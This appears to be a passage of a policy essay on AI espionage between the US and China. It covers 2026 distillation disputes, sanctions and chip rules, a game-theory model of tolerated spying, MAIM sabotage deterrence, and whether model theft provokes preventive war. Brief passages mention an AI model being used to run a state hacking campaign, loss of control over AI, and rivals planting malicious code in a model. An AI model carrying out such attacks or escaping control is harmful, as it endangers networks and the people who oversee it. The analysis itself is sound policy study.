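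The same day, the public learned that the Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them (IANS, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). The order was dated 24 July, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026), so it became public nearly three months later, after the summit. The department cited the risk to sensitive information, a reason that would apply even if DeepSeek had never copied anything.

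The measure with the largest effect restricted access to computing power. The United States already barred the sale of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted these rentals. Data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must identify their end users, and sales of chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries face extra licensing requirements, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

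The rule could hurt Chinese labs more than any sanction for theft so far. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on people familiar with the companies, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. But the chip controls began in 2022, well before the dispute over distillation, and are meant to keep China behind in AI. Washington would probably have wanted the November rule even if nobody had copied an American model, so the rule is poor evidence of how harshly the government punishes theft.

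The clearest case of restraint came in June. A panel of American agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling to them. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reports that DeepSeek was accused of helping China's military and intelligence services, and ties the delay to a meeting between Trump and Xi. The US had already been willing to put a Chinese AI firm on the list, adding Z.AI in January 2025. Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation in July, but none appear to have followed by late November.

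### What China accuses American agencies of

China's public accusations are mostly about hacking by American intelligence agencies. In 2022 its national computer virus centre accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace research. In December 2024 a Chinese government cybersecurity body said that a suspected American intelligence agency had stolen trade secrets from a research institute for advanced materials and a large energy and digital technology company. Police in Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list in April 2025 over attacks connected with the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's standard time, partly through employees' phones. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the accusation.

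These accusations are hard to check, because the Chinese agencies published only their own evidence. Some American spying on Chinese technology companies is better documented. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked, which newspapers reported in 2014, described how the NSA got into the servers of the telecommunications company Huawei and obtained source code for some of its products. American officials replied that they don't pass such material to American companies.

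China's complaint closest to AI concerned Nvidia, the American chipmaker. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain whether the AI chips it sold in China contained hidden ways to track them or shut them down. Nvidia denied that they did. In the 2026 dispute, Chinese officials have mostly alleged unfair treatment rather than spying. In October the commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the definition of national security to suppress Chinese firms, threatened unspecified "necessary measures", and asked Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

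China mainly accuses American agencies of classic espionage, while the United States also accuses Chinese companies of copying products. American companies have little reason to copy Chinese products in return, because Kimi K3 and several other leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them.

### Why the response stayed small

Protecting trade best explains what Washington held back, because reporters have directly linked the stalling of the June listings to fear of friction with Beijing. In November Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed curbs on chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations. Washington had shown similar caution over the hacking of U.S. telephone companies. It sanctioned a Chinese contractor in January 2025 (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury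 Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*, 2025) but reportedly shelved further sanctions later that year. China could do real damage in return. In 2025 it had restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets.

The dates mostly fit as well. The administration issued accusations before the May and September summits, and the sanctions over Ding came more than three weeks after Xi had gone home. But the November rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi again. A week earlier, Bessent had said publicly that the Commerce Department was late to act against Megaspeed. Officials must have begun drafting the rule before then, but the embarrassment may have made it harder to delay. If so, publicity pushed the government towards a tougher measure, as the deniability explanation predicts, although the scandal was about smuggled chips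 rather than stolen secrets.

Deniability explains little about this case. American officials publicized the copying themselves, in unusual detail, and seventeen days later Trump had tea with Xi at the White House. Beijing's denial may still have helped a little. The agencies had accused Beijing only of probably knowing about the copying, so Trump could receive Xi without seeming to forgive him for ordering the theft. The long silence over the DeepSeek order would also fit this explanation if officials kept it quiet to protect the summit, but slow paperwork could explain the delay too.

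Reciprocity explains some of Washington's behaviour but not its restraint over distillation. American agencies spy extensively in China, which gives Washington a reason to avoid a fight over espionage in general. But it could sanction Moonshot without putting any American agent or intercept at risk, and American companies do little similar copying that retaliation could threaten. If reciprocity were the main reason for restraint, the United States should have been harsher over distillation, where it loses most. Trump had remarked in 2025 that Americans did such things to China too, but in 2026 his officials did not use that to excuse the copying. They called it theft, and Beijing denied it had happened.

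Mutual benefit hardly applies here. A satellite photograph of a missile silo can reassure the country that takes it without giving that country a missile, but a distilled model gives the copier some of the original's ability, which the American government doesn't want China to have. If anything in the 2026 dispute was reassuring, it was the agreement to talk openly about AI incidents.

The American account leaves little doubt about which companies did the copying, but the Chinese state's role is much less clear, which probably explains why Washington aimed at companies. In Ding's case, prosecutors pointed to his talent programme application and his praise of China's AI policy, but the judge still threw out the counts that depended on a benefit to a foreign government. If Beijing merely did nothing while private companies broke their contracts, there was, strictly speaking, no state sponsor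 for Washington to tolerate. Doubt about Beijing's role doesn't explain the June decision, though, because the agencies had already approved the listings when the White House held them back.

Washington's response to these thefts didn't follow the harm they caused. It sanctioned a small start-up and its backers but only publicly scolded the six companies accused of copying on an industrial scale. The difference probably has more to do with the law, since a jury had convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets while the law on distillation is much less settled, and with the trouble that sanctions on a company as large as Alibaba would cause. Bessent seemed to endorse limited harm as an explanation when he told an audience in Dallas, on the day of the September advisory, that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Nothing publicly known to have been taken, whether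 by insiders, hackers or distillers, has yet given a rival a decisive lead, so we can't tell from these disputes how Washington would respond to a theft that did.

### The argument for hitting harder

Those who want a much harsher response think Washington judges each theft separately and misses their cumulative effect. Shedd described decades of theft that had strengthened China's armed forces. Just Security argues for a harsher response because capabilities extracted from American models could reach China's military and intelligence services through its policy of merging civilian and military technology. On this view, an advisory does not penalize the companies, so they will carry on. Some members of Congress also want tougher controls regardless of the trade talks. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to rented computing, and senators have proposed letting Congress review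 licences for selling advanced AI chips to China.

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that Washington should punish fraud but not ban distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Every AI lab distils, usually from its own models, and nobody could enforce a ban because any customer with access to a model's answers can turn them into training data. He also thinks that copying explains less of China's progress than many in Washington believe. DeepSeek's efficiency breakthrough in January 2025 came mainly from a change in how it trained its model through trial and error, and Moonshot independently developed its way of running many AI agents together. Stopping the copying would therefore "slow, not stop" Chinese labs. He still wants Washington to be ready to sanction labs that use fake accounts and disguised requests on an industrial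 scale, which is more than it had done by the end of November.

The Reuters report gives some support to both sides. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November, and one person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation at American companies. That suggests copying mattered more to Z.AI than the most relaxed commentators allow. It also suggests that American companies can reduce the harm themselves, without punishment that would put the trade truce at risk. The evidence for both conclusions is thin, because it comes from an anonymous account of one company, and that company released a smaller model the same week that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size.

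## Which conditions would hold if a decisive AI lead were at stake

A theft that gave one state a decisive lead in AI would have no close precedent, since even the stolen atomic bomb design only helped the Soviet Union catch up. Predictions about how the target would respond therefore rest on theory, exercises and guesswork. The fear is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them at nearly all of them. A state that got there well ahead of its rivals might use the new systems to build better ones very quickly, then use its lead to develop weapons nobody else could match. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that such a state might even undermine nuclear deterrence.

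Others doubt that the lead would be so large. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the United States and China to reach each milestone at about the same time. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. But governments act on what they believe, so a target that wrongly expected one theft to ruin it would respond as if it were right. Mitre, a RAND researcher, told a Senate committee that beliefs about a first-mover advantage could become as important as the technology itself.

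### Doubling the loss in the spying game

In "Spies in a Barrel", the model by bin Oslan and Johnson, the target loses x when a spy steals x. To see how higher stakes affect tolerance, suppose the target loses Lx instead, where L is 1 for ordinary secrets and greater than 1 for secrets that could shift the balance of power. As before, α is what a leader gains by letting a discovered spy go and keeping relations good, and δ is how much the leader values the next period relative to this one.

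A leader's average loss in each later period rises from x(1 − α) to x(L − α), so the most he will tolerate is

x⋆ = α(1 − δ) / [δ(L − α)]

The rival's case officer can still earn 1 by stealing everything at once, so he stays within the limit only if

α ≥ δL/(1 + δ)

With α at 0.4 and δ at 0.6, tolerance survives when L is 1 and collapses when it is 2:

| Harm multiplier (L) | Most spying the leader tolerates | Officer's payoff from staying within the limit | α needed for tolerance |
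|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.11 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 1.13 |

Doubling the harm cuts the tolerated level by more than half. The officer then does better by stealing everything, and good relations would have to be worth 0.75 to stop him. In the original game α can't exceed 1, so once L reaches 3 no relationship is valuable enough to stop him. Making the stolen secrets worth more to the officer as well doesn't change this, because it raises the payoffs of both his choices equally.

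The result holds without the model's odd assumption that a leader benefits from good relations only in periods when he has let a spy go. If he receives α in every period, the limit becomes α/(δL) and tolerance requires α to be at least Lδ(1 − δ), which is 0.24 for ordinary secrets and 0.48 when the harm doubles. With α at 0.4, tolerance again holds in the first case and fails in the second, though by a smaller margin.

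Reciprocity could partly offset this, because a leader who benefits from his own spies has more to lose from a breakdown. If he values what they steal at v per unit, L − α becomes L − α − v. With L at 2 and α at 0.4, v would have to be at least 0.93. A country that is well ahead in AI will struggle to gain that much, since its rival has less worth stealing. According to Mazarr, American officials and AI executives assume they are ahead.

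Between equals, however, the value of what each side can steal rises along with the harm it can suffer. If each leader values what he steals at 60 percent of the harm that an equal theft does to him, then at L = 2 he gains 1.2 for every 2 he loses, and tolerance survives easily with α still at 0.4. Reciprocity should therefore hold up better between two countries with similar AI than between a clear leader and a country trying to catch up.

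All this assumes that ending the relationship ends the spying. Expelling diplomats doesn't stop a hacker in another country, and cancelling a trade deal might make him work harder. A government that expected a disastrous theft might still respond mildly to the state behind it and put its effort into better security, because a harsh response would protect nothing. It would look tolerant from outside, but its counterintelligence services would be far busier.

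### A theft that ends the game

Reciprocity depends on both sides expecting to go on spying for years. In the earlier game without trade, a government that cracks down gets a one-time gain of 1. With a discount factor δ of 0.6, a mild response preserves future gains worth 1.5, so both sides hold back.

If there is a 20 percent chance each year that the rival steals something decisive and ends the exchange, future gains are worth only 0.92 and the government cracks down, even if losing the race does it no other harm. If losing also does other harm, a much smaller risk is enough. At 5 percent a year, the government cracks down once that harm exceeds about 4.7, which is less than the 6 it gains from two years of its own spying.

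Whether a theft could end the exchange in this way depends partly on nuclear weapons. James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that AGI wouldn't let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a surprise attack. The attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all the other side's weapons on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal. The defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even with a huge economic lead, the attacker could not safely invade. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, similarly thinks that an early superintelligence might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

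If they are right, the loser of the AI race would be poorer and weaker but could still retaliate, so some reciprocity would survive. That may do little to reassure a government that expects to lose its markets and influence, and it won't help a state without nuclear weapons.

Formal models of the AI race reach conflicting results. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as two players who would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding "wonder weapons", pre-emptive strikes or repeated play makes the rivalry worse. The last result is surprising because repeated play is the usual reason for expecting rivals to restrain themselves. Root also finds that shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, could make cooperation possible.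 By contrast, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is already the rational choice for each country. The results probably differ because the models assign different values to winning relative to the dangers both sides share, and nobody has measured the prize or the dangers.

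### Companies that publish and hackers that need few people

When American analysts discovered Soviet pilots over Korea, nearly everyone who knew worked for the government, so it could choose to say nothing. AI secrets mostly belong to companies. A company that finds foreign hackers can announce it without asking the State Department, and may want to, either to warn its customers or to persuade Congress that its competitors cheat. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to run much of a hacking campaign. Kraprayoon and Ee, in *When AI runs the operations*, cite the case as a sign that other countries also see what AI agents can do for hackers.

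The deniability explanation implies that such announcements should make restraint harder. This one did not obviously have that effect, since news broke a month later that Washington had shelved its sanctions over Salt Typhoon. Companies also don't always disclose break-ins. OpenAI kept quiet about the 2023 break-in to its staff forum until a newspaper reported it the following year. A theft of the company's best model would be much harder to keep quiet, because employees would know about it and investors would want to be told.

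Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that AI eases the shortage of experts that has limited hacking campaigns. With more intrusions, more would be discovered, and governments would find it harder to keep them all secret. There would also be more suspects, because states and criminals that once lacked skilled hackers could run campaigns too.

Investigators often identify hackers by their language and habits, and two governments using the same AI model might leave nearly the same traces. But the company that runs a model can see what its customers ask it to do, as Anthropic did. Attribution may therefore get easier when hackers use a commercial service and harder when they run a downloaded model on their own machines.

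*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a major cyberattack run by AI. Above all, they needed to know who was responsible before choosing a response. Doubt about who is responsible should help a government that wants to avoid a quarrel, and surveys suggest that it also makes the public less keen to retaliate. But an adviser who can't tell whether an intruder is a rival state, a criminal or a malfunctioning AI system also can't tell whom to call to have it stopped. In the same RAND collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller adds that covert attacks such as hacking, sabotage and assassination undermine deterrence, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish an attacker it may never identify.

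An exercise can also make attribution look easier than it is. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two congressional committees played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing. The designers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Because somebody had noticed and attributed those operations, the agent probably learned little from them about the ones that stayed hidden.

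Even perfect secrecy would help only a government that wants to hold back. Schuessler's doubt about applying Carson's theory to Taiwan also applies here. A government that thinks losing would be as bad as a wider war has little reason to hold back, even if secrecy would let it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using espionage to keep the peace in an AI race, under an arrangement called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

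Their reasoning starts with a state that sees a rival racing for sole control of superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. They therefore expect the state to act before the project is finished. It might secretly spoil the rival's training runs, hack its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. If both sides expect this, neither should make an open bid for dominance. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, which works through the threat of retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM the sabotage comes before the rival can dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

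This is preventive attack, mostly by covert action, but it depends on espionage. A state needs spies to detect a bid for dominance in time to sabotage it, and to distinguish that bid from an ordinary AI project it can leave alone. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely at first on their own spies and later, perhaps, on agreed inspections. A government that accepted this would have a new reason to tolerate foreign spies in its AI industry, since a rival that can see that no secret project is under way has less reason to sabotage the projects it knows about. Such tolerance would resemble the 1972 agreement to leave satellites alone, but it would apply to spies inside AI facilities.

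Delaney infers that people who favour MAIM might want AI companies not to adopt the highest level of security, so that rivals could watch their progress and, if they decided to act, use hacking instead of missiles. But defences weak enough to let a rival watch a company's progress may also let the rival copy its model. Mueller mentions deliberately leaving American AI facilities open to attack as a way to reassure China, but points out that this would be hard because the industry is large, has a good deal of spare capacity and belongs mostly to private firms.

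MAIM also changes the role of attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter a reckless project even if no one can prove who did it, because the project fails either way. That may be true, but it doesn't help a government whose data centre has burned down decide whom to blame or limit the conflict.

### Objections to MAIM

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, responded to the proposal within days. Mazarr has since restated their case. He doesn't find the threat credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in what the three call a "hair-trigger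 balance of AI terror".

They also doubt that a state would give up its project under threat, since stopping would leave it about as badly off as being sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still steer a rival away from the most dangerous methods, especially letting AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They expect that process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to intervene. They also argue that most of the objections apply to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a fair point about fear and bad intelligence, but less so about the threat of sabotage, which gives each side one more thing to fear.

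Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would in that case sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that a scheme can be unlikely overall even when each step is plausible.

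Better security could make MAIM more dangerous. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, a state that wanted to stop one could threaten it only with missiles. Yet companies need better security against theft, and Mazarr and the other critics want it too. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, gather as much intelligence as they can and make their own facilities harder to destroy, partly by hiding and dispersing them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, so that a country could survive a rival's breakthrough without racing or striking first. In the spying game, resilience would lower L.

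Mazarr proposes that the United States seek a clear view of Chinese AI while hiding much of its own, which may not reassure Beijing. But promises and spare capacity would at least make a mistake less harmful than under MAIM, where a false report could lead directly to an attack.

### False alarms

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how spies could misjudge a rival's progress in AI. They can count chips and data centres, but an important advance may lie in an algorithm. DeepSeek's efficient model of January 2025, for example, surprised American officials. Progress can also come in bursts too fast for analysts to follow, and it happens in many laboratories at once. A rival might also plant false information to seem further behind, leading a government to miss a real breakthrough.

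Suppose a rival is close to a breakthrough in one year out of twenty. Spies notice 80 percent of the time when it is, and raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when it isn't. They will sound the alarm in about 13 or 14 percent of years, and 70 percent of those alarms will be false. They will also miss one breakthrough in five. Spies this good would be very useful to a government that responded to an alarm by asking questions, but if it responded with sabotage, they would start more crises than they prevented.

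The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other some leeway to spy. Arnold's last objection is that it is unclear whether China and the United States would do the same over AI, because much of the information that shows a laboratory's progress would also help a rival catch up.

### Whether clarity calms a rival

Sarah Kreps's essay in the RAND collection gives the best recent argument for mutual benefit, although spying isn't her subject. She thinks the greatest danger comes from the long period before AGI, when governments don't know how advanced their rivals are, what they intend or what would provoke them. The security dilemma is then at its most severe. Kreps therefore prefers faster development, as long as governments and companies can see roughly what others are doing from published test results, the size of training runs and the electricity that data centres use.

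If ignorance is the main danger, a spy who reports accurately on a rival's progress helps both countries. The openness Kreps has in mind would do this with less effort, since spies would have little to add to figures that companies already publish. Governments fall back on spying when openness fails, and Kreps concedes that openness has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. A country that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides its own, and she thinks China might see an advantage in secrecy.

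Accurate intelligence can also alarm a government. In Fearon's example of preventive war, both governments know exactly how much stronger one will become, and the declining one attacks because of that knowledge. The missile gap scare ended peacefully because the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than American officials had feared. If spies found that a rival was six months from a decisive AI lead, their government would be less uncertain but would still have a reason to attack.

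Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, disagrees with Kreps about speed. He expects competition to make companies cut corners on safety, and he warns that a state that believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel an "imperative to strike first". Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments choose, leaving them little time to arrange the openness that Kreps's argument depends on.

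In the same volume, Vaynman and Volpe explain why arranging it would be hard. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about an army's other weapons, but inspectors checking what an AI model can do might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. That could reveal military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement.

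This extends a problem that Vaynman and Andrew Coe found in arms control generally, where inspectors who can check a base can usually also see how to attack it. The problem is worse with spies, because nobody negotiates what they may look at. A state might accept a satellite over its data centres as it once accepted one over its missile silos, but the satellite can't see the software inside. Vaynman and Volpe propose something narrower than a treaty on AI itself, in which a kind of cartel of leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware or marking its outputs. If that worked, governments could learn more about each other's weapons while prying less into everything else.

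### Knowing how far a rival has got, and taking what it has

In nearly all the reassuring cases in the history of espionage, spies learned about something without acquiring it. AI blurs this distinction because a finished model is a file that a spy can copy.

| What a spy gets | How well it shows the rival's progress | Whether it transfers the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of data centres and power lines | Roughly, and with a lag | No |
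| Internal test results | Well | No, though they may show which approaches work |
| Training methods | Partly | Partly, if the thief has enough chips and skill |
| Model weights | Very well | Yes, if the thief has the chips to run the model |

The mutual-benefit explanation works best for the top of the table. A target loses little when a rival learns its test scores, and it may gain if the scores show that it is not about to take over the world. At the bottom, theft gives the rival what the target was racing to build, and the target has no reason to welcome that unless it is more afraid that the rival will panic than that the rival will make progress.

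A spy who can read a model's test results can often reach its weights as well. A target that discovers him can't tell whether he came to read the results, copy the weights or sabotage the model. Ben Buchanan described the same ambiguity in ordinary networks, but more is at stake here. Delaney points out that China could try to insert malicious code into an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might then hesitate to use the model for military work. It would help if laboratories kept weights on machines that almost nobody could reach and test results somewhere less protected, because a rival could then stay informed without being able to steal the model. Companies would have to do this without admitting it, which their lawyers would dislike.

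Distillation, the copying at issue in the 2026 dispute, gives the copier some of a rival model's ability. But it reveals little about the rival's next model and does not show whether a secret project is under way, so it provides little reassurance to offset the harm.

### Whether theft prevents an attack or provokes one

A state that expects to fall far behind has a motive to attack while it still can, but stealing its rival's models gives it another way to keep up. Delaney argues that a large lead, and with it the need to attack, may never appear if takeoff is fairly slow or if the country that is behind can go on stealing models well into it. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this view, good security can increase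 the risk of war by denying a frightened state a less drastic way to protect itself.

The argument has a large gap, which Delaney acknowledges. A stolen model needs chips to run on, but China has fewer than the United States and Russia has fewer still. Theft might keep such a country close to the leader without making it feel safe. In the earlier example of preventive war, a declining state attacks because its rival's chance of winning a war will rise from 30 to 80 percent. Theft would prevent the attack only if it held the rival's future chance to about 34 percent, so a partial catch-up would not be enough.

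That example assumed that the damage war would do to the declining state was worth only a tenth as much as the disputed territory. If the damage were worth seven-tenths as much, the state would wait no matter how much stronger its rival was about to become. Nuclear weapons raise the damage to at least that level in most disputes between states, which is a reason to think that theft matters less to the decision to go to war than Delaney's argument implies.

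The leading country sees theft differently. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which the race might lead to preventive war. It finds the probability low in absolute terms, but higher for a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than for one to prevent a monopoly. The revised abstract, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same ranking for preventive attacks. It makes sense that a state with a monopoly would be more willing to attack, because it is already stronger, knows that AGI works, and can see what it would lose. A state that is behind would have to fight a stronger rival over a technology that may not arrive.

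Theft therefore weakens the trailing country's motive to attack and strengthens the leader's, because it ends the leader's monopoly. Suppose the only country with AGI learns that its rival has copied the weights and will need two months to install enough chips to use them properly. During that time, the leader could restore its lead by attacking a few data centres. The theft itself isn't an attack, and both governments have tolerated spying for decades, but here a mild response would mean losing the lead. If Burdette and Demelash are right about which side is more dangerous, theft looks more likely to cause a war than to prevent one, though neither is likely.

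A single theft just after one country had pulled ahead would be the most provocative. Steady theft over many years might keep any country from gaining a monopoly, so no country would have one to defend. The American response to distillation so far fits this, since the copying kept Chinese companies closer behind and Washington didn't treat it as an emergency.

### Players who had to choose

RAND's Day After AGI exercises put people in something like this position. Girven describes them as two-hour tabletop sessions that RAND has run 52 times. A player acting as national security adviser leads the discussion, and the others work out what a sudden AI crisis means for the United States and what the president should do.

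In the Two Moonshots scenario reported in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response than those who didn't. They all saw the same scenario, so the difference came from what they already believed about the technology. In terms of the spying game, they disagreed about the size of L. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military promise of AGI when its rival is nervous, though he admits that companies seeking investment have every reason to exaggerate it.

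The game Intelligence Rising goes further and lets players attack. It typically has four teams playing governments and other leading actors in the AI race. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative system, and the game's developers say this worry has grown. Burdette and Demelash think attacks of this kind, meant to prevent a monopoly, are less likely. Players were probably readier to fight than real governments would be, because they know from the rules that the technology will arrive and they face no real retaliation.
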